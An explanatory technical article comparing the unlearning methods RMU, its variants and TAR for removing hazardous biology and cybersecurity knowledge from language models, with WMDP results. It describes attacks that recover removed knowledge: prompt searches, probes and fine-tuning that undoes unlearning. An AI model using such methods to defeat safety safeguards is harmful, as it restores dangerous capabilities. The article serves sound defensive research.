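# RMU, TAR and ELM: how well three unlearning methods remove knowledge from language models

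## What unlearning is and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge, without changing its other abilities. The field grew out of privacy concerns, and its early methods mostly deleted single records or facts. With large language models, researchers have turned to removing whole subjects, including the parts of biology and computer security that could help someone do serious harm.

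*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which replaces the model's internal signals on the unwanted topic with a random direction. The first released version was slightly different and was called CUT, a name that still appears. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains the model against simulated attempts to undo the safeguard. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which teaches the model to write about the topic as a novice would.

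### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are fixed by training. They stay the same for every text, and a developer who publishes a model publishes a file of its weights. The *activations* are the numbers that each layer computes for each token of a particular text. A model's knowledge of virology is stored somewhere in the weights and affects an answer only through the activations.

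*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of texts. In each step, a program feeds in examples, measures the error in the model's predictions and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes fewer. It freezes a layer's original table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

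B and A are thin, so they have far fewer entries to train than W. In GPT-3, a square table of weights can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. Hu and colleagues found that a thickness (the "rank") of one or two could be enough, and at rank two B and A together hold about 49,000 entries. When training ends, the developer can add BA into W, and the model runs as fast as before. Gandikota and colleagues use ELM to train adapters of this kind on the model's early layers. Anyone who wants to train the knowledge back in can also use adapters to reduce the number of entries they train.

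TAR is sometimes wrongly expanded as "task arithmetic refusal". *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes task arithmetic, which is a separate technique. It subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then adds the difference to a model to give it a skill, or subtracts the difference to remove the skill.

### Why remove knowledge instead of training the model to refuse

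Developers usually safeguard a model by training it to refuse harmful requests. This changes when the model answers but leaves the knowledge in its weights, and people have found many ways to reach it. One way is a *jailbreak*, an input built to get past the refusal. Another is fine-tuning, which can remove refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a handful of fine-tuning steps was enough.

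The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the web page that announced the first version of the work, describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from a model entirely, whereas refusal training teaches the model to suppress it. If the knowledge were gone, even a successful jailbreak would get nothing useful. Complete removal is the aim, and tests are needed to show whether a method achieves it.

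A developer could also filter out dangerous texts before training. Gandikota and colleagues object that this requires expensive retraining each time someone adds a topic to filter. Li and colleagues add that most users have no say over a model's original training data, and that an adversary may restore the filtered information by fine-tuning.

Much security knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, so removing it makes a model less useful to both. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original model to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, which requires the provider to check who its customers are. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

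### Forget sets and retain sets

Developers cannot identify and delete the weights that store a model's knowledge of a topic such as virology, so they specify that knowledge with example texts. The *forget set* contains texts on the topic to be removed, and the *retain set* contains texts on which the model's behaviour must not change. Training alters the model's behaviour on the forget set while penalising any change on the retain set.

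Li and colleagues used scientific papers as the forget set for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set for cybersecurity. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia. These choices set the boundary of what is removed. If a harmless neighbouring subject resembles the forget set and is missing from the retain set, nothing in the training protects the model's knowledge of it.

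They also kept the test questions out of the training texts, since they wanted a method that generalises from a sample to a whole domain. The separation is not complete. The biology forget set includes papers from which the question writers had worked, so a low score after unlearning is good evidence about the material in those papers and weaker evidence about the rest of the field. (Tamirisa and colleagues also use "forget set" and "retain set" for the test questions themselves, which can confuse a reader who moves between the papers.)

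### WMDP: a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Most comparisons of these methods use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

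A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the WMDP benchmark uses a proxy. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is general biology or computing, which should survive unlearning. The top level is directly dangerous instructions, which they excluded. WMDP tests the middle level, expert knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues assume that a model without the middle level will also lack the top level.

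Li and colleagues could partly check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive ones, because they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small openly available model, on these questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Both times, its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This supports the proxy for biology, but the check covers only one model and one method, and with 122 questions the margin of error is several percentage points. There is no equivalent check for cybersecurity.

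The testing software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as its answer. The model cannot abstain, so pure guessing scores 25% on average, which is the practical floor. On the biology questions, a guesser would usually score between about 22.5% and 27.5%, so differences within that range mean very little. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it has some information about which ones they are.

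In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology and 55.3% on cybersecurity, while Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% and 44.0%. The cybersecurity scores have much less room to fall, which matters later when calculating how much of a drop a tester has reversed.

Li and colleagues note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may lack the reasoning to assemble facts into a working sequence of steps. They say a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference seems reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but it is much less reliable for an unlearned model, because the developer trained the model to lower such scores, and the training could do so without removing the knowledge.

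### MMLU and MT-Bench: what should survive

The standard test of general knowledge is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing again scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

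An average over 57 subjects can hide a serious loss in one of them. If a model's virology score dropped by 26 points and nothing else changed, an equally weighted average would fall by less than half a point. Li and colleagues therefore also report scores for the MMLU subjects closest to the removed topics, including virology and computer security, where damage from careless unlearning appears first. Some tests use tinyMMLU, a shortened version. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's full MMLU score accurately. But tinyMMLU averages fewer than two questions per subject, too few to detect damage to a particular related subject.

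Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model can still write, so researchers often use MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. A second, strong language model grades the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They also found that model judges tend to favour longer answers, and warn that absolute grades may shift when the judge changes.

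Li and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as judge, while *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing how safety training survives fine-tuning, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A drop in score within one paper is therefore informative, but a gap between papers may be due to the judge. The scale runs from 1 to 10, although Li and colleagues mention a maximum of 9 (and report 9.13 for GPT-4).

MT-Bench can also miss damage from unlearning, since its questions mostly lie far from the removed topic. A model can answer questions about travel well and still produce gibberish when asked about viruses. Gandikota and colleagues therefore ask the unlearned model to write on the removed topic and measure the *perplexity* of the result under a different model. Perplexity is low when the second model assigns high probability to each next token, as it does with ordinary prose. Repetitive text can also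 have low perplexity, so the measure is best read alongside samples of the writing.

### Removal, suppression and levels of access

An unlearned model can score 25% on WMDP either because the knowledge is no longer in its weights (*removal*) or because the knowledge is still there but does not reach the output (*suppression*). The ordinary test can give identical scores in both cases, so telling them apart requires trying to recover the knowledge.

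A tester can try to recover unlearned knowledge at three levels. At the first, the tester changes only the prompt, by rephrasing a question, translating it or searching automatically for a string of characters that brings out the answer. At the second, the tester reads the activations, often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to pick out the right answer from the numbers inside a layer. If the probe finds answers that the model fails to give, the knowledge has survived inside the model. If the probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a simple classifier finds only what the layer represents in a simple form. At the third, the tester changes the weights, usually by fine-tuning the model, and then asks the questions again.

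How much each level matters in practice depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Release | Change the prompt | Read the activations | Train the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| API (users send text to the developer's servers) | Yes | No | No |
| API with fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes, through the provider |
| Open weights (anyone can download the file) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When outsiders can only prompt a model through an API, prompt tests measure the risk directly, because they never see the activations. A probe can still help the developer by revealing suppressed knowledge before someone finds a prompt that elicits it.

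The third level is a fine-tuning API. Customers submit training data, but the provider runs the training and serves the resulting model, so it can apply unlearning again before the model goes into use. Li and colleagues therefore exclude recovery by fine-tuning from the threat that RMU is meant to counter. The defence works only if the provider repeats the unlearning for each customer's model, and if doing so preserves any legitimate skill the customer paid to add.

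Once a model's weights are released, they cannot be withdrawn. Anyone who downloads them can prompt the model, read its activations and train it in private for as long as their budget lasts, so fine-tuning tests matter most. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR for this case. They assume an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps. They exclude attackers who can afford a large fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could build an unprotected model anyway. They also exclude jailbreaks. RMU and TAR were therefore designed for different problems, and a fair comparison has to state which level of attack it tests.

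### The recovered share

Studies use different models, and these start from different scores, so a bare accuracy figure after a test is hard to compare. A tester who brings one model back to 50% may have undone most of the unlearning, while 50% on a stronger model may be a modest gain. The recovered share puts such results on one scale:

**recovered share = (accuracy after the test − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)**

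If a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% afterwards, and 50% after a tester fine-tunes it, the test has recovered 20 of the 40 lost percentage points, so the recovered share is one half. A share of zero means the test recovered nothing, and a share of one means the model is back to its original score. The share can exceed one if fine-tuning teaches the model things it didn't know before unlearning.

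When a tester fine-tunes a model on texts about the topic, the recovered share alone does not show whether the fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. The share is also unreliable when unlearning has lowered the score only a little. If unlearning takes a model from 44% to 28% on the cybersecurity questions, the gap is 16 points, so a chance variation of two points in the final score changes the recovered share by 12.5 percentage points.

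The recovered share also doesn't measure how much unlearning damaged the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model very resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with random noise. The model would score 25% on WMDP, and a short round of fine-tuning would recover nothing, so its recovered share would be zero. But it would also score 25% on MMLU and be unable to write a sentence. Any claim that a model has forgotten a subject therefore needs to be reported with the model's general-knowledge score and some measure of its fluency.

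Ilharco and colleagues tried to make a language model less toxic by training it in reverse on toxic text, so that each step made such text less likely. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to zero, but the model's perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, which means it had almost entirely lost the ability to model language.

A model that can no longer write well has not necessarily forgotten the targeted knowledge either. LLMU, one of the older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. The model still answered 59.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, down from 63.7%.

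## RMU: replacing activations with a random direction

RMU computes its training loss from a language model's activations, whereas standard training computes it from the outputs. Li and colleagues started from the idea that activations encode a model's knowledge, so changing them changes what the model can do. If virology text produces meaningless activations at an early layer, the later layers receive no useful information from it.

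### The objective

RMU trains one copy of the model and keeps a second copy frozen as a record of how the original behaved. Before training, the program draws a random vector u with entries between 0 and 1 and scales it to length one. The target is u multiplied by c, a number the developer chooses, and u stays the same throughout training.

Write h(t) for the activations that the model in training computes for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) for the activations of the frozen copy at the same layer. The objective is then:

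**forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set**

**retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set**

**total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss**

The squared double bars denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of two vectors. The forget loss is low when every token on the unwanted topic produces roughly the same vector, c·u. The retain loss is zero when the model produces the same vectors for ordinary text as it did before unlearning, and α sets the weight of this loss.

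Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a token in a virology paper has the activation (4, 3), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is c times u, or (6, 8). It differs from the activation by 2 and 5, so the squared distance is 4 + 25 = 29. The activation has length 5 and the target has length 10, so training has to turn the vector a little and double its length.

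Activations depend on the weights, so the program can only move the activation by changing the weights. In one update, it runs a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text through the model, and the same retain text through the frozen copy. It computes the total loss, calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect that loss, and adjusts those weights slightly to lower it. After one update, the activation in the example might be (4.4, 4), with a squared distance of 18.56.

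At the first update, the two copies of the model are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss affects the weights. As the weights change, the activations on ordinary text drift, and the retain loss pulls them back. With α at 1,200, the setting for Zephyr-7B, a drift of 0.01 in squared distance adds 12 to the total loss. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, the program alternates between them after each update.

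Li and colleagues measure the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. In those layers they train only the feed-forward parts (MLPs), because they think the knowledge is stored there. They searched for the best layer and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B, which has more layers. They set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two models, while α ranges from 350 to 1,600 across the three.

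### Why damage at one early layer spreads

RMU leaves most of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers unchanged, but when the model processes virology text, the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows what this does to individual facts by splitting the forget loss into two parts. One is the squared distance from the average activation to the target, and the other is the spread of the activations around their average. If we add a second token to the example, with activation (8, 5), the average activation is (6, 4). Its squared distance from the target is 16, and the spread is 5. These add up to 21, which is also the average of the two tokens' separate squared distances, 29 and 13. Reducing the loss therefore moves the activations toward the target and also pulls them closer together.

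Squeezing the activations together destroys the distinctions between them. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget that a man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If every token in both statements ends up as the same vector, the later layers can't distinguish the parents, so the model has to answer questions about either parent's job the same way.

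Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that when the activations are c·u plus small random errors, the model's scores for possible next tokens become partly random and it loses confidence in its choices. To check this, they had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and recorded the score of the top token each time. These scores were generally lower after RMU, which fits the gibberish that unlearned models often write on the removed topic.

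The length of the target seems to matter more than its direction. In CUT, the first release, Li and colleagues pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice. When they analyzed the method, they found that it worked by making the activations longer, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same length, and performance did not drop. On Yi-34B, activations on the forget set grew sharply after about 200 updates, while those on harmless biology and computing texts stayed close to normal, even though training did not include these texts.

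### Results on three models

Li and colleagues report accuracy in percent for WMDP and MMLU, and a grade out of 10 for MT-Bench. Each cell gives the scores before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
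| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

On biology, RMU removed between 82% and 89% of each model's lead over random guessing and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. All three models still score higher on biology than chance would explain, and Mixtral-8x7B is nine points above guessing, so some of the knowledge still affects their answers on an ordinary test.

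The older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse than RMU. Of these, SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, to 43.8%, but the model's MT-Bench grade fell to 1.43. The comparison may favor RMU, because SCRUB and another of the older methods, SSD, come from image classification and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to text.

RMU's losses are concentrated in the subjects closest to the forget set:

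| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

These MMLU subjects have only a hundred or so questions each, so a change of a few points could be chance. The drops in virology and computer security are far too large to be chance. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and two of the three models scored at about chance level on them after RMU. Li and colleagues say that RMU removes too much here. The damage did not spread to chemistry, which they did not try to unlearn. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the WMDP chemistry questions before and after, and the other two models lost 3.2 points and half a point.

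### The authors' own attempts at recovery

Li and colleagues wanted to protect models that outsiders reach through an API, and their tests reflect this. For their prompt test, they took two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, and reworded them so that the original Yi-34B model refused to answer. A program then searched for a string of characters that would draw out an answer when added to the question. It succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor.

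Two questions on one model are weak evidence, and Dang and colleagues' analysis gives another reason for caution. The search program chooses which characters to change by calculating how each change would affect the model's output. If the activations at the unlearned layer are close to c·u whatever the prompt, the calculated effects are near zero and the program can't tell which changes would help. Dang and colleagues count this as a strength of RMU, and it is one against this kind of search. But the search could then fail even if the knowledge is still in the weights, and a different way of choosing prompts might not have the same problem.

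Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the unlearned models, and the probes scored only slightly above chance. But Li and colleagues concede that RMU may hide knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

Their fine-tuning test supports the same conclusion. They unlearned Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. The test used the first release of the method, and some of the recovery may be new learning, since the forget set is itself text about the subject. Still, they conclude that RMU does not protect a model whose weights are public. For open weights, they claim only that people could not misuse the unlearned model without training it further.

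### Adaptive RMU: scaling the target to the layer

Choosing c is awkward because activations have different typical lengths at different layers. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31 with c fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10, where activations on the forget set started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward the target. From layer 11 on, they were already longer than 6.5. Their length hardly changed during training, the forget loss did not converge, and the model kept its knowledge. (Nothing in the formula forbids activations from shrinking toward a shorter target. This is something Dang and colleagues observed, and they don't fully explain it.)

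In tests at layer 7, a larger c lowered WMDP accuracy faster and aligned the activations more closely with u, but it also markedly reduced MMLU accuracy.

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the activation's original length:

**target = β × ‖h₀(t)‖ × u**

In the earlier example, the activation (4, 3) has length 5. With β at 5, the value Dang and colleagues used for their main results, the target is (15, 20), which has length 25. At a later layer where the activation has length 40, the target would have length 200, whereas with a fixed c of 10 it would have length 10, a quarter of the activation's length. The program can calculate the original lengths once and store them, so training takes no more computation than before. The developer still has to find β by trial and error, but no longer needs a separate search for c at every layer.

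At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, where RMU already worked, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both in Dang and colleagues' own run of RMU. Its score on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, was also lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.8% for RMU. Adaptive RMU had a larger advantage at later layers, where RMU had failed.

The choice of layer is still important. On Yi-6B, a smaller relative of Yi-34B, Adaptive RMU cut the biology score from 64.8% to 26.1% at layer 7 and 26.2% at layer 9, but only to 63.3% at layer 8. On Llama-3-8B, it worked well at layer 5 and did little at layers 10 to 13. On Mistral-7B, it removed the target knowledge well at layer 11 but also cut the MMLU score from 58.7% to 35.1%. A developer who picks a layer without testing the result could easily end up with a model that has forgotten almost nothing or far too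 much.

### Other changes to the target

If unlearning depends mostly on the random vector's length, its direction can be chosen for another purpose. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one associated with truthful statements. This raised Zephyr-7B's and Mistral-7B's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and both models still unlearned the WMDP material.

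Other researchers have tried to make RMU more efficient or its effects longer-lasting. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) argues that a random vector may partly point toward the topic it is meant to steer activations away from. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, to find directions unrelated to the topic, and keeps only the part of the random vector that lies along them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning easily reverses RMU's changes to activations along the directions in which they vary most, so it applies the forget loss only to the directions in which they vary least.

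Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, drop length from the loss altogether. They penalise only the angle between the activation and the target, and let the program adjust α as training proceeds. In the running example, the angle between (4, 3) and (6, 8) is small and the loss is just 0.04, compared with 29 under RMU. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' finding that length matters most, and the results are mixed. Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and MMLU accuracy, both corrected for guessing, into one score between 0 and 1:

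| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Angle-based variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A score of zero means that general knowledge collapsed to about the level of guessing. The angle-based variant scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B, and Adaptive RMU scored zero on Mistral-7B, although Dang and colleagues had got good results on that model at several layers. RMU clearly beat the original model's score only on Mistral-7B. The settings that made RMU look so effective in 2024 evidently don't carry over to newer models, and a search for new settings may not find any that work.

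### When the forget set and retain set overlap

Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set than with the harmless biology texts they had collected, because training on text close to the topic tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. This makes it harder to reduce RMU's damage to introductory virology by adding harmless biology to the retain set.

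Dang and colleagues tested Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B with the harmless biology and computing texts as the retain set. When they applied it at most of the layers, the model forgot almost nothing. It forgot most at layers 6 and 10, but its MMLU score fell to about 30%. The forget and retain sets share much of their vocabulary, so the two losses push the same activations in opposite directions.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, designed a variant called SRMU for this situation. It first compares the average activations on the two sets, entry by entry, and gives each entry an importance between 0 and 1. In the version that worked best, the importance depends on the ratio of the forget average to the retain average:

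**importance = log(1 + forget average ÷ retain average), divided by the largest such value**

Each entry's target is the product of a constant, the entry's importance and a randomly chosen +1 or −1. Suppose two entries average 3 and 1 on the forget set, and both average 1 on the retain set. The logarithms are 1.39 and 0.69, so the importances are 1 and 0.5. With a constant of 10 and signs of + and −, the target is (10, −5). The first entry's target is larger in magnitude because that entry is more specific to the unwanted topic.

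Chen and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B with both kinds of retain set:

| Retain set | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Wikipedia text | RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia text | Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Wikipedia text | SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| Same subject | RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
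| Same subject | Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| Same subject | SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia text, the three methods are too close to rank confidently. With the overlapping retain set, SRMU removed about ten points more biology knowledge than RMU and kept slightly more general knowledge, but the model still answered 38.3% of the biology questions correctly and lost six points on MMLU. Chen and colleagues describe the method as effective under overlap, which seems generous. They tested only one model and did not try to recover the knowledge by prompting, probing or fine-tuning.

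They also removed or changed parts of SRMU one at a time, using Wikipedia text, and concluded that it needs both the importance values and the signs. MMLU fell to 51.7% without the importance values, to 28.8% with every sign fixed at +1, and to 24.8% with every sign fixed at −1. But the results barely changed when they replaced the signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, much as in RMU, so the direction seems to need some randomness but not specifically random signs. A target of zero produced almost no forgetting, which agrees with Dang and colleagues' observation that short targets have little effect.

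Shkabrii and colleagues tested RMU with more overlap between the facts to forget and the facts to keep. They taught a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19% (chance is 12.5%). Trying other layers and settings did not fix this. Their own method, PINT, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. PINT has no target vector. It only requires that the final activations carry no information about the next token, so the activations for different facts can stay different.

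Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single word from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can also disrupt an unlearned model's answer.

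## TAR: training against simulated fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo RMU. TAR simulates this kind of attack during unlearning. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker might, measures the result, and adjusts the original model so that the same fine-tuning would restore less of the removed knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues apply TAR in two stages. They first use an ordinary unlearning method, which lowers the model's score on the unwanted topic but doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. They then train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks to make the unlearning harder to undo.

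### The initial safeguard

A developer could use almost any unlearning method for the first stage. Tamirisa and colleagues designed one called Random Mapping. It resembles RMU, but it uses a fixed rule to assign each token its own random vector and pushes the token's activations toward that vector at every layer.

The loss depends on the angle between the activation h(t) and its random vector r(t):

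**forget loss = average of 1 − |cosine of the angle between h(t) and r(t)|**

Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and the random vector is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. If training turns the activation to (3, 4), the cosine similarity rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.2. The activation's length does not affect the loss. A second term, the next-token prediction loss on the retain set, preserves the model's other abilities.

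On Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Random Mapping alone cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average, so this first stage offers little protection by itself.

### The outer loop

The second stage has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack, and the outer loop changes the model that the developer will release. One pass through the outer loop works as follows:

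1. The program copies the current weights, θ, and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps, usually on text from the forget set.
2. It runs the attacked copy on other forget-set text, which the attack did not use, and computes a *tamper-resistance loss*. This loss is low when the attack has failed.
3. It calculates how to change the weights of the attacked copy to lower that loss.
4. It discards the copy and applies those changes to θ, along with changes that protect the model's general abilities.

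The objective of the outer loop is:

**total loss = λ × average of T(attack(θ)) + R(θ)**

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, T is the tamper-resistance loss, and the average runs over the sampled attacks. R is the retain loss, which the program computes on the weights before the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues set λ to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemistry. The retain loss has two parts:

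**R(θ) = average of (prediction loss + ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²) over the retain set**

The first part is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the squared distance that RMU also uses, except that h₀(t) comes from the model as it stood after the first stage. (The paper's step-by-step listing of the algorithm takes h₀(t) from the original model instead.)

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer updates, each with one 64-step attack, for a total of 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. To get more out of each attack, they treated its intermediate weights as the results of shorter attacks. If the program computes the loss after every fourth step, one 64-step attack provides 16 attacked models. Training a fairly small model still took eight high-end processors, and they list the computation needed to scale up as a limitation.

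Longer simulations gave better protection. Across simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, each increase in length kept a later attacker's loss high for longer. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant by using more computing time for the simulations.

### Meta-learning in reverse

The program calculates its changes for the attacked weights but applies them to the original ones. An exact calculation would trace how a change in each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift:

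**attack(θ) = θ + shift**

TAR uses a *first-order approximation*, which ignores how changing the original weights would change the attack itself. Suppose an attack raises one weight from 2.0 to 2.3. If the update from the tamper-resistance loss would lower the attacked weight by 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight to 1.9, assuming the attack would still add 0.3 and end at 2.2. From the new starting point, however, the attack might add a different amount and end at 2.28.

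The technique comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. A well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning, also has two nested loops. Its inner loop fine-tunes the model on a sample task, and its outer loop looks for starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning give good results. TAR instead looks for starting weights from which fine-tuning on the forget set still gives bad results after many steps.

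### Why the loss maximises entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the negative sum of each token's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in *nats*. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which is equivalent to guessing at random. TAR's loss T is the negative of the entropy, so lowering T raises the entropy.

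Suppose a model has a two-token vocabulary and gives each token a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on text in which the first token is correct, which moves the prediction to (0.9, 0.1) and lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats. The outer step changes the original weights so that the entropy after an attack is higher. The next time, the same attack might move the prediction only to (0.8, 0.2), which has an entropy of 0.500 nats. If training raises the entropy after the attack to 0.693 nats, the attacked model gives both tokens equal probability. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 11.76 nats.

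An earlier method for smaller language models, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), takes the more obvious approach of reversing the attacker's loss. Fine-tuning lowers the *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. In the example, the attack lowers it from 0.693 to 0.105. MLAC trains the model so that the cross-entropy is high after an attack.

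Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with maximising cross-entropy. It has no upper limit, so training can diverge. Even when they capped it, the model learned to produce a very high loss in the first few steps of the attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. This would slow an attacker at the start, but the attacker would then recover quickly. When they maximised entropy instead, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

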